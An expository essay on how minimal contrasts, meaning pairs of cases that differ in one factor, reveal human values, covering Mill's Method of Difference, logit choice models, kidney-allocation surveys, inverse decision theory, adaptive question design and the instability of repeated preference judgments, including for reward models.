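# Minimal contrasts in human behavior as evidence about values

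## What a minimal contrast is and how choices are modelled

A minimal contrast is a pair of cases that differ in only one respect. If a person responds differently to the two cases, that respect is the natural explanation, so researchers treat the difference in response as evidence of what the person values. Economists, moral philosophers, and engineers who train AI systems on human judgments all reason about human choices this way.

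A survey about kidney transplants offers a concrete case. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In one of their comparisons, Patient A has waited seven years, has no dependent children, is of normal weight and has a 5% chance of rejecting the organ. Patient B has waited three years, has two dependent children, is underweight and has a 2% chance of rejection. The patients match on everything else in the survey: life years gained, working hours after the transplant, drinking and criminal record. Suppose that a respondent gives the kidney to A. Now change one number, so that A too has waited only three years, and ask again. This time the respondent picks B. (The edited comparison is an illustration and not part of the study, which repeated some comparisons but did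 not alter them one factor at a time.)

The original comparison and the edited one form a *situation contrast*, a minimal contrast between two situations that each require a separate response. The change from A to B is a *switch*. An *option contrast* is a minimal contrast between the two options in a single choice, such as two patients who differ only in how many years they have waited. Neither comparison above is an option contrast, because A and B differ in several ways.

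An answer to an option contrast indicates whether a factor counts for or against an option. Someone who picks the patient with the longer wait presumably counts waiting in a patient's favor, but one such answer is little evidence of how much, since the other patient had no advantage to outweigh. The switch in the kidney example is better evidence of how much waiting counts, because four extra years were enough to outweigh B's advantages, and without those years B was chosen. A consideration's *trade-off weight* is how much it counts against another consideration in a person's choices.

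### The form in Mill and in linguistics

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), called this kind of reasoning the Method of Difference. It compares an instance in which a phenomenon occurs with one in which it does not, where the two have "every circumstance in common save one". That circumstance is then the effect of the phenomenon, its cause, or an indispensable part of its cause. Mill's example is a man shot through the heart. We conclude that the gunshot killed him because he was fully alive a moment earlier and nothing else had changed. Mill added that the circumstance may produce its effect only together with others present in both instances.

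Mill contrasted this with the Method of Agreement, which looks for the one thing that many instances of an effect share. That method fails where an effect can have several causes. To adapt an example of Mill's, two extremely generous people might share just one circumstance of their upbringing, and it need not have made either of them generous. The Method of Difference avoids this problem, but pairs of instances that are known to differ in only one way seldom occur naturally. Experimenters therefore make them, for instance by taking a bird from its cage and plunging it at once into carbonic acid gas.

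Linguists also use pairs, such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in one sound and are different words. This shows that English treats the two sounds as distinct. Researchers now use the same method to test what language models know about grammar. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes how testers take two sentences that differ in exactly one element, one of which breaks a grammatical rule, and credit the model with knowing the rule if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

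Comparing a pair of sentences is more informative than checking whether ungrammatical sentences get low probabilities. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. A well-formed sentence about a rare topic can be less probable than a garbled one about an ordinary topic. A good pair keeps the message, length and word frequency nearly constant, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar.

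Hu and colleagues also give an example of a bad pair: "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second sentence is ungrammatical, yet a model could reasonably assign it a higher probability because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". The name is a *confound*, something that varies along with the factor of interest and could explain the response instead. Even a one-word edit can introduce a confound. GPT-2, an early language model, gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", and Hu and colleagues point out that messages about several moons are rare. However few words differ, a pair is minimal only if nothing else that affects the response changes along with the factor of interest.

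### The logit choice model

To estimate trade-off weights from choices, a researcher needs a model of how values produce choices. People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so a model in which they always choose the option they value more does not fit. The *logit choice model* instead assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage in value. For choices between two options, it is also called the Bradley-Terry model.

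Give each option a value V, and add a random part for whatever else sways the choice. Under standard assumptions about the random part, the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the probability of choosing option i as exp(V_i) divided by the sum of exp(V_j) over all the options. With only A and B on offer, dividing top and bottom by exp(V_A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))).

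Only the difference in value appears. That fits a point in *Utility-based Choice Theory*, another textbook chapter: utility, the economists' term for an option's value to the chooser, has no zero point, so only differences between options matter. If an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)),

where d lists the differences between the options (A minus B) and w lists the trade-off weights. The product w·d means: multiply each difference by its weight, then add up the results. Keswani and colleagues use this model in an equivalent form, in which w·d equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

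We can work the kidney example by hand with made-up weights. Suppose each year of waiting counts 0.4 in a patient's favor, each child counts 0.3, each percentage point of rejection risk counts 0.1 against them, and body size doesn't count.

| Factor | Weight | A minus B, original | Contribution | A minus B, edited | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years waiting | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
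| Children | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Rejection risk (points) | −0.1 | 3 | −0.3 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Sum (w·d) | | | 0.7 | | −0.9 |

In the original comparison, w·d is 0.7, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%. In the edited comparison, w·d is −0.9, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + exp(0.9)), or about 29%. Someone with exactly these weights who answered each comparison once would choose A in the original and B in the edited version a little under half the time, which is one reason to repeat the questions.

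AI developers use the same formula. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, with the better one labelled. Developers train a *reward model* on these pairs to score responses as people would, and its score serves as V. They then train the AI system to produce responses that score well.

### Why ordinary behavior leaves values open

In practice, the researcher knows the choices and has to infer the weights from them. Many different values can produce the same behavior, partly for arithmetic reasons. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the underdetermination problem.

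Imagine a committee that allocates kidneys, and suppose that among its patients every two extra years of waiting happen to come with one extra child. If one patient has k more children than another, that patient has also waited 2k years longer. With w₁ as the weight on a year and w₂ as the weight on a child, w·d comes to k(2w₁ + w₂). Any two committees with the same total 2w₁ + w₂ will then behave identically. Here are four for which it equals 1:

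| Weight per year | Weight per child | Chance of choosing a patient with four more years and two more children | Chance of choosing a patient with four more years and equal children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 88% | 83% |
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 88% | 94% |

The committee in the top row cares only about waiting, and the one in the third row cares only about children. The committee in the bottom row counts having children against a patient. We cannot tell these committees apart from their ordinary decisions, even with a million more of the same kind.

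Factors in real life tend to occur together, often because they have common causes. Later in *A System of Logic*, Mill considers how one might learn from experience whether protective tariffs make a country rich. Comparing two nations alike in everything but their tariffs would settle the question, but Mill thought such a pair impossible even in principle, because nations that agreed in everything else would also agree in their tariffs. A country's position, interests and opinions shape its laws and also affect its wealth in other ways. Similarly, when a shopper pays more for ethically produced coffee that also tastes better, the purchase alone doesn't show how much each quality mattered.

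The same problem arises with reward models. If the better response in most preference pairs is also the longer one, a model that scores length will fit the labels about as well as a model that scores quality. Length is then a *shortcut*, a superficial feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

The remedy, shown in the last column of the committee table, is to hold the number of children equal and let only the waiting time differ. The four committees can then be told apart. A situation contrast also isolates one factor, even when the options differ in many ways. In the kidney example, w·d fell from 0.7 to −0.9, a drop of 1.6, which equals four years of waiting at 0.4 a year. The children and the rejection risk contributed the same amount before and after, so they cancel whatever their weights. In this model, an unlisted factor also cancels if it didn't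 change.

Researchers can also separate the effects of different factors by varying them all at random. Keswani and colleagues drew each patient's features independently and at random, except in repeated comparisons and attention checks. Over many comparisons, this removes the correlation between factors, so a regression can estimate all the weights together. This design is probably more efficient when there are many factors, but a one-factor edit lets a reader see what changed without trusting a fitted model.

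### Conduct, survey choices and stated judgments

Both designs require a researcher to write the options, which is rarely possible outside a survey. But "behavior" includes more than *choices in surveys*, where the options exist only as descriptions. It also includes *conduct*, meaning what people do when the outcome is real, and *stated judgments* about what matters or which act is right. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, treats both a customer choosing between products and a respondent picking a number from 1 to 5 as an agent facing a set of options. The same mathematics applies to both, but the evidence differs in quality.

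People's conduct has real stakes, but it seldom provides pairs of choices that differ in only one respect. Survey designers can come closer to such pairs, but the answers don't decide who gets a kidney, and Keswani and colleagues caution that laypeople's answers to hypothetical cases may differ from the decisions of medical professionals. The researchers also collected stated judgments by asking participants who finished all five sessions to rate how each feature had influenced them, rank the eight features and describe their strategy. These reports differed from the preferences that the researchers inferred from the same people's choices.

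Such a gap between reports and choices does not show that either is wrong. A report requires some insight into one's own choosing, which a choice does not. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about language models, that a model never trained on the word "grammatical" could have learned the structure of the language and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

### What one-factor contrasts leave ambiguous

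Choices alone cannot identify the overall size of the weights. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, includes a scale parameter that multiplies every value and shrinks as the random part of the choice grows. This parameter cannot be identified from choices either, because doubling both the weights and the spread of the random part leaves every probability the same. So a respondent who hardly reacts to waiting time may care little about it, or may care and answer carelessly. Choices can still identify the ratios between weights. With the numbers above, one child counts as much as three-quarters of a year of waiting, however random the person's answers are.

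Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes it harder to infer values from them. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Similarly, the kidney respondent may think that a long wait gives a patient a claim in fairness, or may assume that a patient who has waited seven years must be close to death. If they assume this, the one-line edit also changed how ill they think the patient is. A survey designer can reduce the doubt by stating how ill both patients are. De Font-Reaulx prefers to rely on background knowledge. An observer who already has reason to think that Ben hates anchovies should suspect that he took the can by mistake.

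A weight also doesn't show why a factor matters. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she does not want the flu. A list of utilities can record that she values being vaccinated, but not that she values it for the sake of something else. A switch may also have less to do with values than it appears to, if the edit triggered a bias. Or it may hold only for patients otherwise like these two, as Mill's remark about conjunction implies.

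Some values never come up in any choice. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting such values from revealed ones the value generalization problem, and proposes to solve it by inferring some values from others. Someone who cares about health and bodily safety, for instance, will not want the scorpion. A minimal contrast cannot supply that inference, because it is evidence only about the factor that someone thought to vary.

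## How a change of response locates a trade-off

The kidney respondent chose Patient A when A had waited seven years and Patient B when A had waited three. The *indifference point*, the level of a factor at which a person's choice changes from one option to the other, lies somewhere in between. With the made-up weights above, B's other advantages are worth 0.9 and each year of waiting is worth 0.4, so A's longer wait offsets B's advantages when A has waited 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 years longer than B, or 5.25 years in all. An observer who did not know the weights but saw the choice change at 5.25 years could infer that 2.25 years of waiting exactly offset two children and three points of rejection risk.

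A single change of response shows only that the indifference point lies somewhere between the two situations, and that range is as wide as the difference between them. How much work it takes to narrow the range depends on whether the observer can construct informative cases or has to wait for them to occur.

### Inferring a threshold from a doctor's decisions

Inverse decision theory infers how people weigh two kinds of mistake from the yes-or-no decisions they make under uncertainty. Others proposed it for doctors' treatment decisions before Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions an observer needs to see. Their running example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can't be certain that the patient is having one, but the patient's records and test results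 imply some probability q.

The decision can turn out in four ways, and the doctor attaches a cost to each. These numbers are invented:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 30 | 10 |
| Send home | 120 | 0 |

On average, treating costs 30q + 10(1 − q) and sending the patient home costs 120q. Treating is at least as good when 90q ≥ 10(1 − q), which means q ≥ 0.1. A doctor who minimizes expected cost therefore treats everyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack and sends everyone else home. In general the threshold is

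c = F / (F + M),

where F is the extra cost of a false alarm (here 10 − 0 = 10) and M is the extra cost of a miss (120 − 30 = 90). So c is the relative cost of a false alarm, and it lies between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of F to M matters. A doctor with F = 1 and M = 9 would make exactly the same decisions.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know M or F, but sees the doctor send home a patient with a 9% chance of a heart attack and treat one with an 11% chance. The threshold c must lie between 9% and 11%. Since M/F equals (1 − c)/c, this doctor treats a miss as between about 8 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

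If the two patients differ in a single test result, they form a situation contrast. The theory doesn't require the patients to be this similar, because it assumes that q is the only thing about a patient that affects the decision. A 40-year-old runner at 9% and a 75-year-old smoker at 11% then count as nearly identical cases. This strong assumption fails if the doctor is also quicker to treat older patients, because age is then a confound.

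Observers can check for some confounds of this kind by splitting the decisions into groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating the threshold c separately for patients with and without insurance. If c were 10% for insured patients and 20% for uninsured ones, a miss would count nine times as much as a false alarm in the first group and four times as much in the second. A difference in treatment rates alone would not show that the thresholds differ, because one group may contain more people with a high risk of a heart attack.

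### How many decisions an observer needs

Any threshold between the highest q that the doctor sent home and the lowest q that the doctor treated fits the observations. Such an estimate is within ε of the true c if the observer has seen at least one patient in the strip of width ε just below c and at least one in the strip just above it. Write f for the density of patients near the threshold, so that each strip holds a fraction fε of all patients. The chance that n patients all miss a given strip is (1 − fε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nfε). With two strips, the chance of failure is at most 2exp(−nfε). To keep it below δ, the observer needs

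n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (fε).

If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, then f = 1, and each strip of one percentage point holds 1% of them. Locating c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes ln(40)/0.01, or about 369 decisions. If most patients are clear-cut and such a strip holds only 0.2% of them, it takes about 1,845 decisions. Halving the permitted error doubles the number. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that for any method there are problems in which it needs a number of decisions proportional to 1/(fε).

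When every case is clear-cut, f is zero. The doctor treats every patient who is certainly having a heart attack and no patient who certainly isn't, so every threshold between 0 and 1 fits the record equally well, however many such cases it includes. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point with a traveler who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveler, so the decision cannot distinguish people who care most about public health from people who care most about freedom of movement. The two groups would disagree about a traveler with some symptoms and no test result.

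This result is slightly surprising, because uncertainty adds the person's beliefs to the unknowns, which could make values harder to infer. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that the observer knows q for every patient and that the doctor uses the same q. In practice, an observer would have to estimate q, and the doctor's own estimate might differ. A doctor who starts treating at a true risk of 10% may have a threshold of 20% and believe the risk is twice what it is. Laidlaw and Russell extend the theory to doctors who ignore part of the evidence, but they still assume that people minimize expected loss, which people often fail to do.

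### Bisection, price lists and titration

An experimenter who can describe hypothetical patients does not have to wait for one near the threshold. The quickest procedure is bisection, which puts each new question in the middle of the interval that remains. For the doctor with c = 0.1, it goes like this:

| Chance of a heart attack in the question | Answer | Interval left for c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Treat | 0 to 50% |
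| 25% | Treat | 0 to 25% |
| 12.5% | Treat | 0 to 12.5% |
| 6.25% | Send home | 6.25% to 12.5% |
| 9.38% | Send home | 9.38% to 12.5% |
| 10.94% | Treat | 9.38% to 10.94% |
| 10.16% | Treat | 9.38% to 10.16% |

Seven answers narrow an interval of width 1 to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. Three more would bring it below 0.001, while the passive observer would need about 3,700 decisions, ten times as many as before.

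However, bisection relies on the doctor's answers about imaginary patients, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge risks differently when they read a description than when they decide from experience. The method also requires every answer to be right. If the doctor mistakenly declines to treat at 12.5% on the third question, the interval becomes 12.5% to 25%, and no later answer can bring the true threshold back into it.

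Economists often use a *price list*, which shows all the questions at once. Each row might offer 100 euros today or a larger sum in a year, with the later sum rising from row to row, and the respondent marks where they would start to wait. *Elicitation using multiple price list formats* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2006) describes the format as relatively transparent and notes that it gives people a simple incentive to answer truthfully. However, the answers show only an interval in which the respondent's switching point lies, and the layout of the list can influence them, though the paper concludes that a suitable design can control for this influence.

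In *titration*, or the staircase method, each question depends on the answer to the previous one. Falk, Becker and colleagues, in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, used it to measure patience in 76 countries. Interviewers first offered a hypothetical choice between 100 euros today and 154 euros in 12 months, converted into local currency and scaled to local incomes. They then offered 185 euros for waiting to people who had chosen the money today, and 125 euros to people who had chosen to wait.

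Someone who would wait for 130 euros but not for less accepts 154, refuses 125, accepts 139, accepts 132 and refuses 129, so their indifference point lies between 129 and 132 euros. Five such answers sort people into 32 levels of patience, and a price list would need 31 rows to do the same. The amounts run only from 103 to 215 euros, so everyone who refuses 215 falls into the same bottom category, however impatient they are.

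During piloting, some people in countries with volatile prices said that their answer would depend on inflation, or that they would always take the money now because they could not predict inflation. Their choices would have reflected their expectations about prices as well as their patience, so Falk and colleagues told respondents to assume no inflation.

### The cost of small differences

Bisection makes it look as though ever finer differences are ever better. With noisy answers that is no longer true. In the logit choice model, one answer carries information

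p(1 − p)dd′

about the weights. Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, d is the same list of differences as before, and dd′ is the table of products of every pair of entries in d. Information adds up over independent answers, and the inverse of the total gives the approximate variance of the estimated weights.

When the options differ in one factor only, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)d², and the standard error after n answers is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)d²). Suppose that a factor has a true weight of 0.5 and a researcher wants to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1:

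| Difference in the factor | Chance of choosing the better option | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.235 | about 425 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.79 | about 127 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.75 | about 57 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.66 | about 150 |

With a difference of 0.1 between the options, someone whose weight is 0.5 picks the better option 51.2% of the time, and someone whose weight is 0.4 picks it 51.0% of the time. Telling those two people apart takes a great many answers, almost a hundred times as many as when the difference is ten times as large.

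Very large differences also yield little information, because the answer is nearly certain in advance. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to matching a world chess champion against a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. (The last row is only a rough guide, because about one answer in 150 would go the other way and the approximation is poor for such rare events.)

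So "minimal" should mean that few factors change. It should not mean that the factor changes by a small amount.

This is consistent with the heart-attack example, in which the useful patients were those just above or below the threshold. For a patient near the threshold, the two options are almost equally good but carry very different risks. The patience questions work in the same way. Someone with an indifference point of 130 euros finds 100 euros now and 130 euros in a year equally attractive, although the options differ by a year and 30 euros.

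Such a question combines a large d with a p near one half. In the table, a difference of 5 made the answer 92% predictable. If the researcher could offset that difference with another advantage of known value, so that p fell to 50%, each answer would carry information of 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, and 16 answers would be enough.

Noise does undermine the inference from a single switch between two very similar situations. A doctor whose answers vary a little will sometimes treat the patient at 9% and send home the one at 11%.

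### Choosing questions by algorithm

Bisection and titration vary one number. With several unknown weights, there is no single midpoint to ask about, so researchers use algorithms to pick the next question from a large pool. One obvious rule, asking the question whose answer the algorithm is least able to predict, has a flaw that bears directly on minimal contrasts.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for plates. The speed can be anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second, so asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could tell those two speeds apart.

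They then proved that *volume removal*, a popular selection method that tries to eliminate as many candidate sets of weights as possible, has a worse flaw. Under its scoring rule, no question scores higher than one with two identical options. Whichever option the person picks, every candidate's plausibility score falls by half. The rule counts this as progress, even though the candidates' relative plausibility hasn't changed.

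Their alternative is to maximize *information gain*, which equals the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. When the options are identical, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. Suppose instead that the options are 2 and 8 meters per second, and that half of the candidate owners would certainly pick the slow speed and half the fast one. The algorithm's uncertainty is still one bit, but knowing the owner's weights would remove all of it, so the gain is one bit.

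Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 15 people who judged simulated driving and ball-tossing robots and 12 who judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, without knowing which method a question came from. In all three tasks they found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the theoretical argument doesn't depend on them.

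In further simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a cost and stopped asking once no remaining question was worth its cost. They set the lowest cost for questions in which one feature differed much more than any other, because people might find these easier to interpret. Such questions are close to "minimal" in the sense the table supports, where one factor changes by a lot.

Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, compared the approach directly with titration by asking 58 students to choose between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later. In some sessions a staircase adjusted the immediate reward, and in others an algorithm picked the question likely to reduce uncertainty the most. They then checked how well the estimates from two sessions on the same day agreed.

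With the algorithm, agreement between sessions reached 0.9 (1 is perfect) after 7 questions. The staircase had not reached that level after 42. When the students came back a month later, reaching it took 6 questions with the algorithm and 39 with the staircase. Among 35 patients with substance use disorders, it took 11 with the algorithm and 27 with the staircase. But both sets of estimates depend on an assumed formula for how rewards lose value with delay, and the algorithm selects its questions to suit that formula, so good agreement between sessions does not show that the formula is correct.

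For reward models, Shen and colleagues recommend *D-optimal* selection, which picks the set of comparisons whose total information has the largest determinant. The kidney committees show what the determinant adds. Among their patients, k more children always came with 2k more years of waiting, so every ordinary comparison has dd′ equal to k² times

| | Years | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 4 | 2 |
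| Children | 2 | 1 |

The determinant is 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0, and it stays zero however many such comparisons the committee makes, which is why a million more decisions would not help. If these ordinary comparisons contribute a times this table, and comparisons in which only waiting differs add b to its top left entry, the determinant becomes (4a + b)a − 4a² = ab, which is positive whenever the data include both kinds. An algorithm that maximizes the determinant will therefore select minimal contrasts when ordinary data lack them, even without an instruction to hold other factors equal.

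Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two datasets of prompts, using responses from three language models. Two versions of D-optimal selection performed best and were the most stable. Rules that selected for unpredictable answers tended to pick responses of similar value, regardless of how much they differed in other ways. A rule that selected for the largest predicted gap in reward tended to pick comparisons whose outcome was already obvious.

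However, the labels in this experiment came from existing reward models, so it could not show whether people would find the selected comparisons hard to judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) leaves open how much a better reward model improves the AI system trained with it.

Selecting comparisons can also magnify a systematic error. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when language models act as judges, labeling preference pairs in place of people, the choice of comparisons changes how much each of a judge's errors counts. For example, if a judge favors long responses, comparisons chosen for large differences in length would give that bias more influence than a random set would.

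### Holding attributes equal across the options

Designers of choice experiments, the surveys that economists use to estimate trade-off weights, long considered similarity between options wasteful. *A Comparison of Ordered Categorical versus Discrete Choices* lists minimal overlap as one of four principles of efficient design, meaning that the options should share as few attribute levels as possible. In the information formula, an attribute that is equal in both options has a difference of zero, so the answer provides no information about that attribute's weight.

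That reasoning assumes the amount of noise is fixed, but people answer more carefully when there is less to compare. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults, reported in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (2018). Each question described two health states by five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety) and asked which was preferable. All five attributes could differ in some groups, while three were always equal in others.

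Making some attributes equal across the options cut the share of people who abandoned the questions from 13.7% to 9.6%. It also raised choice consistency by 33%, which in the logit model means that every weight grew by a third relative to the random part of the choice. Adding colors to highlight the remaining differences raised consistency by 64% to 67% over the plain version.

A rough calculation suggests that greater consistency makes up for some or all of the lost information. As long as no answer is close to certain, the relative precision of a weight is proportional to the square of consistency times the share of questions in which the attribute varies. With three of five attributes equal, that share is 40%, and 1.33² × 0.4 is about 0.7, a net loss of about 30% per question. With color, 1.64² × 0.4 is about 1.1, a small gain. The calculation leaves out the people who would otherwise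 have dropped out. Jonker and colleagues likewise expect better answers to make up for part of the lost efficiency. They suspect that the best amount of overlap is between none and the three attributes they used, but they did not test other amounts.

Overlap also changes which attributes people take into account. When the options differ on every attribute, many respondents consider only one or two. If the options are equal on the attribute that usually decides their choice, they have to consider another. *Effect of level overlap and color coding on attribute non-attendance* reports that respondents attended to two of five attributes on average without overlap or color coding, three with either one, and four with both.

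Newer results are less uniform. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* (Jiang, Street and colleagues, 2025) compared designs from four construction methods among 1,432 Australians. The designs either had overlap, meaning that two of the five attributes were equal across the options, or had none. Overlap raised the estimated share of people who considered all five attributes under every method, in one case from 24.6% to 54.2% and in another from 28.4% to 30.8%. Under three of the four methods, it also raised the share who seemed to consider none of them. The statistical model behind these estimates assumes that everyone who considers an attribute gives it the same weight, so people who care little about an attribute may appear to ignore it.

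Overlap changed the estimated weights as well as their precision, which is the most awkward finding for a researcher who wants to know what people value. In the Dutch experiment, overlap reduced the emphasis on the first and last attributes in the list. Jonker and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because attributes in those positions tend to draw extra attention whatever their content. If they are right, some of the weight that people appeared to give to mobility and anxiety in the ordinary design came from the position of those attributes in the list.

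## Inconsistent answers and how many repetitions are needed

People often answer the same question differently on different days. If someone's answer changes when a comparison is edited, they may have reacted to the edit, or they may have changed their answer for unrelated reasons. To judge which is more likely, a researcher needs to know how often answers change when the question stays the same.

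### How often people change their answers

Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney survey to measure how inconsistently people answer. They analyzed the 404 participants who completed at least three valid sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished three sessions answered each of them six times. The survey randomized the order of the features and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared, which made the repeats hard to recognize.

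*Response stability* is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks Patient A in nine of ten presentations is 90% stable. Depending on the comparison, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's most frequent one.

People's answers were most stable on two comparisons in which seven of the eight features favored the same patient. They were less stable when the features were evenly split, with two or four favoring each patient. The kidney example comes from one of these evenly split comparisons, between a patient who had waited seven years and a patient with two children.

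The measure somewhat overstates consistency when there are few repetitions. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would agree with their own most frequent answer 66% of the time on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller project, found similar rates. It asked people to judge kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analyzed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, stability was at least 99% on three pairs of patients about which nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs it was between 86% and 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

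Judgments of AI responses may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. We would expect 68% overall agreement if people gave their more common answer 80% of the time, since two independent answers would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

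Few researchers check whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language technology research reported this.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one pair, they took 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

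A better predictor of inconsistency is how close the two patients are in value to the respondent. Both kidney projects estimated each person's trade-off weights and found that answers were less stable when the patients' weighted totals were close. In the larger survey, part of this association may be an artifact, because someone who answers erratically gets small estimated weights, and small weights make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found the association on the controversial pairs.

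### How many observed switches are real

A person's settled answer is the one they would give most often if asked the same question many times. Suppose that an edit to a comparison changes the settled answer of 5% of people, that everyone gives their settled answer 90% of the time, and that a researcher asks 1,000 people each version once.

For 950 people the settled answer is the same in both versions. They still give different answers if exactly one answer is a slip, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. That makes 171 false switches. The other 50 people give different answers if both answers are settled or both are slips, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. That makes 41 real switches. So only 41 of the 212 observed switches, or 19%, are real.

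Repeating the questions improves this quickly. If the researcher asks each version five times and takes the majority, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. There are then about 16 false switches and 49 real ones, so 75% are real. The table gives the percentage of observed switches that are real for other numbers of answers and other levels of stability, with the share of true switchers still at 5%:

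| Answers to each version | 80% stable | 90% stable | 99% stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 72% |
| 3 | 19% | 48% | 99% |
| 5 | 30% | 75% | over 99% |
| 7 | 43% | 91% | over 99% |

The chatbot judgments were near the first column, the controversial kidney pairs were slightly below the second, and the uncontroversial pairs were in the third. At 80% stability, most of the observed switches are false even with 14 answers per person.

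Making a larger edit often takes less effort than adding repetitions. With 90% stability and one answer to each version, 66% of switches would be real if the edit changed the settled answer of 30% of people instead of 5%. A large edit can also leave both versions far from a person's indifference point, where answers are more stable. However, a larger edit gives a less precise estimate of the indifference point.

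The number of repetitions needed also depends on whether the researcher wants to know which people switched or only how many. Slips are equally likely in both directions, so they cancel out in a group total. In the example, if all the true switches go from A to B, 12.6% of people will appear to move from A to B and 8.6% from B to A. Dividing the 4-point difference by 0.8, to allow for slips among the true switchers, gives the true figure of 5%. With enough people, this estimate doesn't need five answers to each version, but it can't identify who switched.

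Simply counting all changed answers is much riskier. If people were 88% stable and the edit affected nobody, 21% would still give two different answers, the same as in the example with 90% stability and 5% true switchers. A researcher should therefore repeat the unedited comparison and check whether answers change more often after the edit than on the repeat.

### Why repeated answers are not independent

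These calculations assume that each answer is independent of the others, but people may remember what they said and repeat it. If someone recalls their first answer to each version and gives it four more times, the five answers contain no more information than one, and the share of real switches is 19%, not 75%. The data would still look as reliable as possible, because measured stability would be 100%.

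A person's mood, tiredness and interpretation of the question also carry over between answers in the same session. Someone in a hurry on Monday may consider only waiting time in every comparison that day. The average of n answers with a correlation of ρ between each pair is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.25, five answers give the same precision as 2.5 independent ones.

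Spreading the repetitions over several days and hiding them among other comparisons reduces the problem, and both kidney projects did this. But participants drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger survey, about one in nine completed all five sessions. Those who stay may well be more conscientious than those who leave, and if so, their answers are more stable than other people's would be.

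### Two models of noise

A researcher who writes the comparisons has some control over stability, although it is a fixed input in the table of repetitions. In the logit choice model, stability depends only on the difference in value between the options.

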